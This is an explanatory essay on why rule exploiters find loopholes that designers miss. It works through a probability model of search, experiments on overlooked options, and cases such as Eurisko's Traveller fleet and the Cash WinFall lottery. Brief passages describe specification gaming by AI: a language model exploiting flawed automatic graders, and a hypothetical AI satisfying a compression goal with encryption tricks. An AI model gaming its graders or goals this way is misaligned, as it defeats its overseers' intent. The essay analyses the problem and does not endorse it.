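# Why rule exploiters find loopholes that rule designers miss, and what AI search changes

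## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

A loophole is a course of action that a rule's wording permits but its purpose does not. Tax codes, sports rulebooks, contracts and benefit schemes all contain loopholes, and the people who find them often did not write the rules. Careless drafting explains some of this. Another explanation is that the writers of a rule consider a limited set of ways to act under it, while the people who live under it are more numerous, want different things and keep searching for as long as the rule stands. If that is right, even careful writers will miss loopholes, and other people will find more of them as searching gets easier. AI systems make some kinds of searching much easier, so this explanation now applies to software as well as to people such as tax lawyers.

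Suppose a town council passes this rule: "No vehicle may stay in a parking space on Market Street for more than two hours." The council wants spaces to turn over so that shoppers can find one. During an eight-hour shift, a shop assistant on the street moves her car to the next space every two hours, three times in all. She obeys the rule, but her car spends the whole shift in spaces that the council meant for shoppers.

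The council here is the rule designer, meaning anyone who writes or amends a rule, such as a legislator, regulator, game maker, programmer or contract drafter. The shop assistant is a rule exploiter, someone who gains by acting within a rule's wording but against its purpose. Her option space is everything she could do under the rule, including in combination with other rules. If a separate bylaw exempts vehicles loading goods, her option space also includes keeping a box of stock on the back seat, even though the Market Street rule has nothing in it about boxes. The software counterpart of a loophole is an exploitable flaw.

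In *Gaming the System*, the computer scientist Robin Hill defines the term using sets. Rules R accept a set of things M, while the designers intended to accept a set G. Gaming the system means constructing some X that is in M but not in G. On Market Street, M contains every pattern of parking in which no single stay exceeds two hours, and G contains the patterns that free up spaces for other people. Moving the car along the curb is in M but not in G. Hill also offers two conjectures, which she leaves open. However far designers narrow R, some such X will remain, and however far they widen it, they will still exclude something they wanted. Reducing one problem tends to worsen the other. If the council banned drivers from returning to the street on the same day, it would fine a shopper who came back for a forgotten bag.

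The AI researchers Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) use a similar test in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They count a strategy as a loophole if it complies with the rules as amended so far and exploits something those rules leave underspecified. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier defines a hack more narrowly, as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated. That last condition matters for the argument about search because some loopholes are deliberate, and so are not evidence of what designers overlook. Lobbyists, for example, work to get provisions into tax bills for their clients, sometimes with the sponsoring legislator's knowledge.

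### Four differences between designers and exploiters

People who think exploiters have the advantage over designers tend to conflate four differences between the two sides: how many attempts they make, what they want, how much they have to find, and how long they have. Any one of these differences could exist without the others.

A search attempt is one independent try at finding a loophole, by a person or a program. If four council officials each try out five ideas on the draft, the designers have made 20 attempts. If 10,000 drivers use Market Street and each looks once for a way around the rule, the exploiters have made 10,000. In tax law, people search for loopholes professionally. Schneier's Belfer Center essay compares the thousands of tax attorneys and accountants who do this to the "black-hat researchers" of computer security.

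People with different objectives try different things, however many of them there are. The officials imagined people who want to park, but an advertising firm wants people to look at a van with a poster on its side. A limit of two hours per space barely hinders the firm, since a billboard that changes position all day gets more attention than one that stands still. Ten thousand commuters might never think of this, because they would all be searching through similar options. Schneier includes this difference in objectives in his definition of hacking, which is the pursuit of an outcome other than the one the system was optimized for.

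Exploiters also have an advantage because they need only one open loophole, while designers have to close every one that matters. This would be true even if both sides had the same number of people with the same aims and skill.

The remaining difference is that the council does most of its searching before the rule takes effect, while the drivers do most of theirs afterward. The US Revenue Act of 1950 let executives pay the 25% capital gains rate on qualifying stock options instead of ordinary income tax, and by 1951, according to *whack a mole is not a winnable game*, many top executives had stock options in their pay. The same essay describes how the designer usually then patches the rule, the player adapts, and the search starts again on the new text.

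Designers can also keep searching for loopholes and amending their rules, but how much this helps depends on how fast they can do it. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), a piece on Schneier's site, contrasts software vendors, who can patch in days, with countries, which generally take years to amend a tax code while lobbyists press legislators to leave it alone. Tax authorities sometimes respond quickly. When a 2017 US tax law capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018, some taxpayers tried to pay their 2018 bills early, and the Internal Revenue Service ruled before the end of 2017 that in most cases this would not work. But another provision of the same law left bereaved military families with tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed that this was a mistake, as the Belfer Center essay notes, yet Congress took two years to repeal the provision, in the SECURE Act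 of December 2019. Better search only helps designers find flaws, so it would not have sped up this repeal, because the tax bills had already revealed the mistake.

### The basic model

Call the chance that one search attempt finds a given loophole its hit rate, p. A single attempt misses with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and so the chance that at least one succeeds is

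1 − (1 − p)^n.

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the formula to eleven studies in which test users or reviewers looked for flaws in computer interfaces. Multiplied by N, the total number of flaws, it predicts how many i people should find together: N(1 − (1 − λ)^i), where λ is the hit rate for an average flaw. It fitted nearly all the studies well, with an average hit rate of about 0.31. At that rate, coverage, the share of existing flaws that a search has found, is about 84% with five people and more than 99% with fifteen.

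The argument about exploiters has force only if loopholes are harder to find than that. Otherwise, 20 attempts by the designers would turn up practically everything, and 10,000 attempts by exploiters would add almost nothing. The table gives the chance of finding a loophole at various hit rates for 20 attempts (the designers), 10,000 attempts (the exploiters) and, for comparison, a million.

| Hit rate p | 20 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Gap between them, in points | 1,000,000 attempts |
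|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 88% | over 99.9% | 12 | over 99.9% |
| 1/20 | 64% | over 99.9% | 36 | over 99.9% |
| 1/100 | 18% | over 99.9% | 82 | over 99.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 2% | over 99.9% | 98 | over 99.9% |
| 1/10,000 | 0.2% | 63% | 63 | over 99.9% |
| 1/100,000 | 0.02% | 9.5% | 9.5 | over 99.9% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.002% | 1% | 1 | 63% |

Designers and exploiters both find the obvious loopholes, and both probably miss the most obscure ones. Exploiters have an advantage mainly on the loopholes in between, with hit rates from roughly 1/10,000 to 1/20. The advantage peaks near 1/1,600, where exploiters are almost 99 percentage points more likely than designers to find the loophole.

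When a loophole's hit rate p is 1/n, n attempts have about a 63% chance of finding it. They will almost certainly find it if p is much higher, and probably miss it if p is much lower. So the band of loopholes that exploiters find and designers miss runs from a hit rate of 1 divided by the number of exploiters' attempts to 1 divided by the number of designers' attempts. Raising the exploiters' attempts from 10,000 to a million lowers only the bottom of the band, to about 1/1,000,000. The 10,000 drivers would have had about a one in ten chance of finding a loophole with a hit rate of 1/100,000, while a million attempts would almost certainly find it.

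Stopping at 20 attempts is sensible for a designer looking for ordinary flaws. For a medium-sized software project, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that about 16 evaluations would be worth paying for and that four would give the best return on the money. But their calculation is based on the average flaw. A designer needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding a loophole with a hit rate of 1/1,000, and doubling the council's attempts from 20 to 40 raises its chance from 2% to just under 4%.

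The practical importance of this depends on how many loopholes lie in the band, which the formula doesn't give. One of Nielsen and Landauer's cases suggests that rare flaws may be numerous as a group. Fifteen people tested a package of office software and found 145 problems between them, and 76 of those were each found by only one person.

The same arithmetic covers the other differences between the two sides. One is time, which increases n. Suppose there are no more exploiters than people in the council's drafting group, and they make only 20 attempts a month. After ten years they have made 2,400 attempts, and their chance of finding the loophole with p = 1/1,000 has risen from 2% after the first month to 91%.

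The one-against-all asymmetry puts designers at a disadvantage even when both sides have equal skill and make equal effort. Suppose a rule has ten loopholes, each side makes 20 attempts, and each attempt has a 1/10 chance of finding each loophole. Over 20 attempts, the designers have an 88% chance of finding any particular loophole, but only about a 27% chance of finding all ten. The exploiters have about a 68% chance of finding at least one that the designers missed, so if one such loophole counts as a loss, the designers are more likely than not to lose.

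### When the two sides have different hit rates

The arithmetic so far gives designers and exploiters the same hit rate, p, but there is no reason they should share one. A hit rate is the chance that a searcher tries something multiplied by the chance that it works once tried, and the first of these varies a great deal between people. It matters for software too. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained a small language model against flawed automatic graders, and in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation set in, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest product of the two chances. Schneier makes the same distinction in Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, where he says AI hackers are "a different animal", not merely faster or more numerous. More speed means a larger n, whereas a different kind of searcher has a different p for each loophole, sometimes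 higher than a person's and sometimes lower.

When hit rates are small, the chance of finding at least one loophole depends almost entirely on the number of attempts, n, multiplied by the hit rate, p. A searcher with a hundredth of the hit rate therefore needs a hundred times as many attempts. Designers may well have a higher hit rate than drivers, because they know what the rule is for and which clauses gave them trouble. But to match 10,000 exploiter attempts at a hit rate of 1/1,000, the council's 20 attempts would need a hit rate of about 39%, nearly 400 times as high.

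More attempts can make up for a low hit rate, but not for a hit rate of zero. If p = 0, then 1 − (1 − p)^n = 0 for every n, so the council will miss the loophole however long it meets. A designer's hit rate is zero when the loophole lies outside the options that designers consider. If every official asks only how a commuter might dodge the limit, spending more hours on the question will turn up more tricks for commuters but never the advertising van.

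Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online wiki, states the problem semi-formally for a programmer who gives an AI system a goal. The programmer considers a set of options, finds the one that scores best on the goal, sees that it is also a good thing to do, and concludes that the goal is safe. The system searches a larger set, which includes the programmer's favorite and an option the programmer never considered. That option scores higher on the goal but is much worse by the programmer's own standards. This can happen even if the programmer correctly ranked every option they considered.

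Arbital's example comes from a 2009 talk. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should seek the greatest gain in compressing its sensory data over time. He expected such a system to do science and make art, since both find patterns in what had looked like noise. In the questions afterwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that the system could instead build devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the keys. Each key would make a long stretch of apparent noise trivially compressible, so this strategy would score far higher than science and art, even though nobody would want it.

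A companion entry, *Missing the weird alternative*, conjectures that a capable person could miss that because people search for options they would be willing to take themselves. Someone trying to open a stuck jar, for example, never thinks of using dynamite. The entry raises the objection that chess players can look for an opponent's best move, which this theory would rule out. It answers that taking another's point of view is a separate mental step, which people can omit and which is easier for familiar aims like winning than for strange ones. The entry more or less admits that this is armchair psychology. Better evidence comes from psychologists' experiments, dating back to 1978, that measure what people leave out of their lists of options.

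It is also hard for a group to notice that its hit rate for some flaws is zero. Nielsen and Landauer show that the overlap between searchers' findings can be used to estimate how many flaws remain. If one person finds 10 flaws on average and two people together find 17, then λ is 2 − 17/10, or 0.3, and the total number of flaws is 10/0.3, or about 33. With ten people, the estimates in their data varied by only about 5%. But the estimate covers only flaws that somebody in the group has some chance of finding. Four officials who all think about commuters will find mostly the same flaws and conclude that they have found nearly all of them, which will be true only of flaws that involve commuters.

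Changing who searches does help. If the council gives two of its 20 attempts to people from the advertising trade, and each has, say, a 30% chance of thinking of the van, the council's chance of finding that loophole rises from zero to 51% with no extra hours.

### What the model assumes

The formula treats the attempts as independent. Nielsen and Landauer thought this reasonable for reviewers who work apart, though individuals in their data found slightly more flaws than the fitted hit rates implied (33% on average, against 31%), which a small positive correlation between searchers would explain. Stronger correlation would sharply lower the exploiters' chances. If the 10,000 attempts amount to 200 distinct ones, each repeated fifty times, their chance of finding a loophole at p = 1/1,000 drops from over 99.9% to 18%. Drivers with different jobs and errands probably don't repeat one another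 that much, but ten thousand runs of a single AI model might.

The arithmetic also treats hit rates as fixed, but in practice they change. Once a newspaper has reported the car-shuffling trick in one town, drivers in the next town will be much more likely to think of it. Hit rates also differ between loopholes, so a search finds the easy ones early and then slows down more than it would if every loophole had the average hit rate p.

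Finally, the formula assumes that everyone who finds a loophole profits from it. The essay *The worst truism in information security* objects to the one-against-all asymmetry on this point, disputing the saying that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders must be perfect. It argues that defenders win when breaking in undetected costs more than the break-in is worth. Without removing any flaws, they can limit what an intruder reaches, make stolen data less valuable, or watch for intrusions and respond. The same reasoning applies on Market Street, where moving a car three times a day takes up some of the shop assistant's working time and a warden may start to recognize the car. If only one finder in a hundred can profit from a loophole with p = 1/1,000, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 drivers profits from it falls from over 99.9% to 9.5%, even though the wording of the rule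 hasn't changed.

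## 1978 to 1987: experiments on the options people leave out

An incomplete list does limited harm if its writers know it is incomplete. The Market Street officials, for example, could keep looking, ask outsiders, or leave room in the rule for surprises. Large gaps are more dangerous when the list feels finished, because then nobody takes these precautions. In the late 1970s, psychologists began to measure how well people notice such gaps and found that they notice surprisingly few, even in subjects they know well.

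### The car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied a diagram engineers use to work out how a complex system might fail. A fault tree starts from the failure, splits it into broad categories of cause, called branches, and lists specific causes under each. Analysts draw such trees for hazards like nuclear waste stores, which have almost no accident record, so the result depends on what the analyst happens to include. The experiment used a more familiar failure, a car that won't start.

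Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) later described the procedure and results in *Facts vs. Fears*. They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car failed to start, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch of the tree would account for. Ninety-three students saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Two smaller groups saw pruned trees, each missing three of the named branches. The instructions for every version included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

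Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition and 5.1% to mischief, or 39% in total. When those three branches were removed, the share for "all other problems" should have risen by 39 points, from 7.8% to 46.8%. The 29 students who saw this pruned tree put it at 14%. They gave most of the missing points to the branches still shown, so the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% and the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%. The 26 students who saw the other pruned tree made a similar mistake. Their tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, which the full-tree group had blamed for more than half of all failures.

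The researchers then repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The last column of the table gives the share of the missing points that participants moved to "all other problems". A consistent group would have moved all of them.

| Participants and missing branches | "All other problems", full tree | Pruned tree | Consistent figure | Share of missing points moved |
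|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing points and the students 16%, though some of the difference may be chance because the groups were so small. But the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing, even though they repaired these faults for a living.

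The consistent figures come from other participants' estimates, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depend on which branches they see, which is enough to answer whether people notice gaps. It doesn't show how often ignition systems really fail.

Another study found the same pattern, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. A council that reads a short list of possible dodges might make the same error, conclude that few drivers will dodge the rule, and see less reason to look for others.

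### Forgotten, or filed under something else?

Psychologists agree that people assign too little probability to the "other" category, an error later named pruning bias, but they have disagreed about its cause. Slovic and colleagues favored availability, the tendency to judge things as likely when examples come easily to mind. On this account, listing a branch prompts people to think of examples they might not come up with on their own. The researchers connected this with Robert Kates's 1962 finding that people on flood plains had trouble imagining floods worse than the ones they remembered. Recent floods set an upper limit on the losses they thought they should worry about.

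Another possibility is that the participants remembered the missing causes but counted them under the remaining branches. The categories in a fault tree aren't sharply defined, so someone who doesn't see a branch for the starting system may count a corroded starter cable as a battery problem, which raises the battery's share. If so, the "consistent" figures in the table are too high.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability, ambiguity and a third explanation, credibility, which is that people might trust the tree to include the important causes. They varied how believable the cover story was. They also separated two steps that the original task had combined, by watching some participants come up with causes of a fault and observing separately how people sorted causes into categories. Availability should produce errors when people generate causes,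 and ambiguity when they sort them. They concluded that biased availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity adds to the error in some cases. The original explanation therefore survived, though some of the missing probability may well have gone into listed categories that people interpreted broadly.

The 1978 research also found that how problems are grouped affects people's judgments even when none are left out. When the researchers presented the same set of problems as two branches instead of one, participants attributed about 30% more failures to it. The amount of detail within a branch mattered little, and participants gave about the same estimate whether a branch was only named or fully spelled out.

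Knowing more about the subject reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In an experiment reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more gave more accurate estimates than people who knew less, but they too failed to adjust fully for the missing categories. The mechanics' results fit this finding better than they fit the claim that experts are nearly as bad as everyone else.

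Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Officials who never think of the advertising van need someone else to point it out. Officials who think of it but assume the two-hour limit already deals with it need to check what the clause covers. If reviewers trust the list of abuses that comes with a draft, the drafters could ask them to write their own lists before they see it. None of these experiments tested the remedies on rules, but the last would take little time or money.

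### Listing actions instead of causes

Participants in the fault-tree experiments judged a list someone else had made, whereas a rule designer usually has to produce the list. Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma studied this task for the US Office of Naval Research. They called it "act generation", meaning coming up with actions that might solve a problem before choosing between them. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summed up the program, which had run 18 experiments on actions and their outcomes in three years. Four of its researchers later published a journal article, *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987).

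Gettys thought that decision theory did things in the wrong order. It typically took the possible actions, states of the world and outcomes as given, and worked out how to choose well among the actions. Even the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, whose field of decision analysis does help clients set out their options, had said that he wanted to "duck" the question of how people structure a problem. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) made the point that experts' skill at judging listed options doesn't help them with an option that isn't on the list. Arbital makes the same point about programmers.

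The early experiments used undergraduates. In one, participants came up with between 2 and 35 actions, with an average of 12. Across several studies, they rarely thought of everything worth considering. Paying them substantial sums for good performance improved neither the number nor the quality of their ideas, so laziness is an unlikely explanation. This suggests that telling a drafting committee to try harder would achieve little.

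Engelmann and Gettys then tested people with nearly every advantage. They asked 12 graduate students in experimental psychology how the university's psychology department could keep attracting talented and motivated graduate students. All of them had spent at least two years in a graduate program, and the researchers told them that a departmental committee would use their ideas. Sessions had no time limit and typically lasted about 90 minutes. When participants said they had run out of ideas, the experimenter asked them to go on, because people in earlier studies had more ideas after saying they were finished. The participants then kept a logbook for at least a week to record any further ideas.

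The first session produced 364 suggestions, about 30 per person. The extra week added 28, or just over two each. After the researchers merged duplicates, 180 different actions remained. The average participant thought of 26 of them, or 14%. The least productive thought of 11 and the most productive thought of 63, about a third. On average, fewer than two of the 12 participants proposed each action.

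The week of further thought therefore increased output by about 8%, while the 12 lists combined contained about seven times as many actions as an average participant had supplied. The researchers called this pool a lower bound. Applying Nielsen and Landauer's formula for pooled searches to these figures gives a total of about 240 actions, including about 60 that no participant thought of. The true total is probably higher, because the formula treats every action as equally easy to think of.

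The experiment's other results were good, which complicates using it as evidence of human blindness. Engelmann and Gettys arranged the pooled actions in a tree with five broad headings, such as educating students and faculty, then narrower groups under each, then specific proposals like a writing seminar. Every participant had ideas under at least four of the five headings. Ten of the 12 proposed giving students more money, which came out as the most valuable action when the participants rated the best ones for their effects and cost. The researchers concluded that people of high intellectual ability can produce a nearly exhaustive set of actions.

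Whether 14% of the pool can count as nearly exhaustive depends on what the list is for. A department needs a few good ideas, so someone who has thought of the best one under each heading loses little by missing a dozen lesser variants. But a loophole may be one of those variants. If the council bans drivers from moving to the next space, a driver can move two spaces along. Having the general idea of car-shuffling on their list helps the officials only if they write the rule at that level, for instance by limiting a vehicle's total time on the street. The participants covered headings far better than specific actions. Even the weakest reached four of the five headings, while the number of narrower groups they covered ranged from 8 to 26.

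It is less clear why the graduate students did so well. The study couldn't compare them with non-experts on the departmental problem, because outsiders wouldn't have known enough to attempt it. So the researchers gave the same students a problem where their training should have helped little or not at all, and compared them with undergraduates. The graduate students again did much better. They also scored about twice as high on a standard test of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. In earlier studies, mechanics and curriculum advisers had been only slightly better than laypeople at listing possible explanations for a set of facts. Engelmann and Gettys therefore drew no firm conclusion about the effect of expertise. A council choosing people to look for holes in a draft might do better with someone who is quick with ideas than with another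 parking specialist.

### From mechanics and students to rule designers

None of these participants drafted rules for a living. The graduate students probably came closest, since they were proposing policy for a real department, but they were looking for actions that would help it, not for ways to exploit its policies. Professional drafters also have months of work, colleagues, earlier versions of the rule, and often complaints from people whom the rule will affect, all of which the participants lacked. A drafter may therefore have several chances to discover what is missing, while a person who estimates shares on a diagram in one sitting has none.

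Some evidence suggests that professional analysis doesn't remove false confidence. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. The case closest to rule design is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, a multimillion-dollar estimate of the chance that a reactor core would melt. A review committee concluded in 1978 that the study had certainly understated its margins of error, though it couldn't say by how much. Critics of such assessments also worried that analysts had left out whole paths to an accident. Both cases concern confidence in a number, which isn't quite the same as confidence that a list is complete, but leaving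 out a path also makes the number wrong.

The experiments also had no opponent, since cars don't break down in a particular way because a fault tree omits it. People do respond to protective measures, sometimes in ways designers don't anticipate, even when nobody means any harm. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which make people feel safe enough to build on a flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss can rise. With a parking rule or a tax code, some people deliberately look for gaps, so an omission should have worse consequences for a rule designer than it had for the participants in these studies.

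These results don't show that designers are worse than exploiters at listing options. Any one driver is as likely as an official to write a short list and think it complete. The experiments also don't test Arbital's conjecture that people search only among the options they would be willing to take themselves, because they measured how much was missing from the lists, not whether the missing items were distasteful or strange. They do support the claim that one person's list is usually far from complete and that the person who wrote it gets little warning of this. This hurts the council more than it hurts a driver because of the one-against-all asymmetry.

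## 1981 to 2024: exploits that makers of games and lotteries missed

Unlike the laboratory studies, commercial games and lotteries have professional designers and players with something to win. Their rules fill a few paragraphs or booklets, compared with thousands of pages for a tax code, so it is easier to see what the designers overlooked and roughly how hard each side searched for loopholes.

### Eurisko and the trillion-credit fleet

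On the July 4 weekend of 1981, players of the science-fiction game Traveller met in San Mateo, California, for a tournament called Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player designed a fleet of warships for no more than a trillion imaginary credits, and the fleets then fought in pairs. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), every ship involved about fifty choices, on things like armor, fuel and engines, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships.

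The winner was Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford who had never played the game before. He had designed his fleet with his own program, Eurisko. His 1983 paper *EURISKO* gives the fullest account of how the program searched.

Lenat gave the program 146 concepts from the game and a sensible-looking starting fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with moderate armor and one huge gun. The program changed something about the fleet, such as the number of ships or their weapons, discarded any version that broke the game's rules, and simulated a battle between the new fleet and an older one. It then compared the winner with the loser and wrote several general design rules, each of which would have correctly predicted the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one held up, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke another, and simulated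 battles with those too. The changes were random at first, but the surviving rules guided the next round. More ships did better than fewer, and small ships did better than big ones. The score for energy guns fell from 500 to 100 out of 1,000 because ships could easily carry enough armor to stop them.

Each simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, and Lenat often left the program running overnight. Johnson puts the number of battles at about 10,000, and Lenat's paper gives 1,300 hours of total computing time. Those figures average about eight minutes a battle, which is within the 2-to-30-minute range.

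The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. A hobbyist's blog, Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), reprints the full list. Seventy-five of the ships were missile ships of a single class, each built inside a hollowed-out asteroid, which made a cheap hull. Most opponents brought about 20 agile ships with light armor and one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, Lenat lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and his opponent lost only five, but that left 81 ships against 15. After three more exchanges, Lenat had 46 ships and his opponent had one. Most of his opponents surrendered within minutes.

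Eurisko discovered one of the fleet's ships by chance. In one simulation, the last survivor on one side was a lifeboat so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it. A losing player could therefore leave such a ship alone in the front line, withdraw and repair all the others, and start the battle again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and gave up. Eurisko also exploited the rule for casualties. A hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The 100 left after the first hit could still run the ship.

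According to Lenat, the game's designers had built a detailed linear programming model of the game and concluded from computer runs that the best fleet was about 20 giant ships. Linear programming finds the exact best option, but only if costs and benefits rise in proportion to the amounts chosen. The casualty rule breaks this condition, because a ship that needs 99 people gains nothing from a 100th crew member but can ignore a whole hit if it has a 101st. If the model left out steps like this, as linear models usually do, the designers could not have used it to find such loopholes.

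The number of attempts can't explain Eurisko's success by itself. Fifty choices with ten values each give 10^50 possible designs for a single ship, and 10,000 battles could test only a tiny fraction of them. The program needed rules to guide it, and it had to search where people had not. Lenat thought it searched there because it had no common sense. Most players borrowed ideas from real naval warfare and got reasonable fleets that the game's makers expected, while the program started with few assumptions about what a good fleet looked like. Lenat's explanation is close to Arbital's conjecture about weird alternatives.

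But some people found the same things. The fleet that came second in 1981 was a less extreme version of Lenat's. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of changes for the following year, complains that "Rocks" and nuclear missiles had won the tournaments, contrary to many people's expectations. He also mentions ships that were impossible to hit, weapons bought only to absorb damage, and "many players" who tried to get around a limit on pilots by using robots. Some of this may describe Lenat's fleet, and Hobby Pages reports that conventional fleets won the two other national tournaments that year. Even so, the draft suggests that players were finding loopholes without Eurisko's help, which supports the general argument about rule exploiters but makes Eurisko look less special.

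The organizers changed the rules for 1982. For example, they banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship nearly useless. Lenat ran the program again. Many of its best designs were now illegal, but its more general lessons still applied, especially that the best choice in this game was usually near, but not at, an extreme. The new fleet consisted mostly of very fast ships with no armor, almost the reverse of the old one, and it also won. The rule changes had closed some loopholes but left others open, or perhaps created them.

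Lenat told Johnson that the organizers had announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. He may have had more warning, because a copy of Housman's draft, dated February 4, 1982, survives in a computer directory labeled with Lenat's initials. Lenat also said that the organizers threatened to end the tournaments if he won again in 1983, so he stayed away.

### How much of the win was the program's?

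Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%. After about every 12 hours of running time, he reviewed the program's output, deleted design rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He wrote that the program produced all the innovative designs but would have wasted huge amounts of time on errors without him, and that neither could have won alone.

Later readers have been more doubtful, mainly because so much of the story depends on Lenat's word. In *HG Starships*, a 1995 online discussion, Munn, Clark and colleagues established that the game's journal had printed the winning fleet and called it the "most unique", without mentioning a computer. One player found the ships so clumsy that he couldn't see how they had won. Another suspected that the weak extra weapons were there to absorb hits, which matches what Lenat had written.

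Some details have also changed over time. An online commenter, jonoff, noticed that the fleet has heavy armor in Johnson's article, while in a 2009 New Yorker article Lenat recalls ships with powerful weapons and "absolutely no defense". The list of the 1981 fleet supports Johnson's version. It fits the story about casualties less well, since no listed class has a crew of 101, though the figure for one class is missing. The trick may have belonged to the 1982 fleet, but Hobby Pages could not find a list of that one.

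There is good evidence that an outsider with a computer won with a fleet that most players would not have built. There is much weaker evidence that the program came up with the fleet and Lenat only tidied it up. Either way, the loopholes were in the rules and the designers had missed them. The evolutionary and AI searches of 2018 to 2026 address how much a program can find with less human help.

### Cash WinFall

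The Massachusetts lottery game Cash WinFall had far simpler rules. Players paid $2 and picked six numbers from 1 to 46, according to the blog post *And Now For Something Completely Different* (2012). Unlike most lotteries, the game capped its jackpot. When the jackpot reached the cap and nobody matched all six numbers, the money "rolled down" into the prizes for matching fewer numbers.

The value of a ticket in a roll-down week can be calculated from the odds and the prizes. There are 9,366,819 ways to choose six numbers from 46. A ticket has about a 1 in 39,000 chance of matching exactly five of the winning numbers, 1 in 801 of matching four and 1 in 47 of matching three. If these matches normally pay $4,000, $150 and $5, the prizes are worth about 10, 19 and 11 cents per ticket. The total is 40 cents, far less than the $2 ticket price.

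Now suppose that a $2 million jackpot rolls down and that players have bought 700,000 tickets for the drawing. Before the drawing, every ticket has the same claim on the $2 million, so the average value of a ticket is

$2,000,000 / 700,000 + $0.40 = $3.26.

A $2 ticket is now worth $3.26. The value falls as sales rise, and on these figures it drops to $2 when sales reach 1.25 million. Someone with a single ticket will still probably lose money, because much of the value is in rare prizes. But a buyer with 100,000 tickets can expect to match five numbers two or three times and four numbers about 125 times, so they can be fairly confident of a profit.

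James Harvey worked this out in January 2005, just before his last semester at MIT. According to The Tech's *Inspector General's Report on 'MIT Group'* (2012), he was looking for an independent study project and planned to compare two bigger lottery games, Powerball and Mega Millions. He noticed the roll-down while looking at other games and established within a few days that playing Cash WinFall could be profitable. Two other groups exploited the game on a large scale, one around a retired store owner from Michigan and the other around two biomedical researchers. Another Tech article (2012) reported that a handful of math and science enthusiasts spent $40 million on tickets over seven years and won an estimated $48 million. That is $2.40 for every $2 ticket, which is what the formula above gives for sales of a million tickets.

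Three groups is very few for a state lottery game. Hardly any players calculated the value of a roll-down ticket, presumably because most people don't buy lottery tickets as an investment. Almost anyone with some training in probability who did the calculation would have seen the opportunity. Harvey did it because he wanted something different from the game, and one person at the lottery doing the same calculation could have found the flaw before the first ticket went on sale. The players' low success rate is therefore a misleading excuse for the designers. If 300,000 people played the game at some point, and each group's discovery counts as one success, then about one player in 100,000 found the exploit. At that rate, 20 attempts by the lottery's staff would have had a 0.02% chance of finding it.

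The lottery also had far more time than it needed to fix the game. ABC News' *Massachusetts Lottery Critics Say Game Cheated Public* (2012) reports that the lottery knew about syndicate betting in 2005, the year Harvey's group started. Six years later, State Treasurer Steven Grossman asked the state's Inspector General, Gregory Sullivan, to review the game. The Office of the State Treasurer's *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General* says that a series of Boston Globe stories in 2011 prompted the inquiry. CBS News' *State Treasurer Wants Review Of Cash WinFall Lottery Game* reports that one of the stories was about a group that had bought more than 80% of the tickets for a drawing and won nearly all of the prize money.

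Sullivan's July 2012 report found that lottery officials had bent and broken their own rules so that these gamblers could buy hundreds of thousands of tickets. In an e-mail that The Tech quoted, one supervisor asked how to join "the club" after retiring. The Boston Globe's *Mass. Lottery Officials Helped High Rollers See Windfalls* (2012) reports that managers supplied extra ticket machines to the biggest player. Gerry Selbee, the retired store owner, said a regional director had thanked him in person for propping up flat sales.

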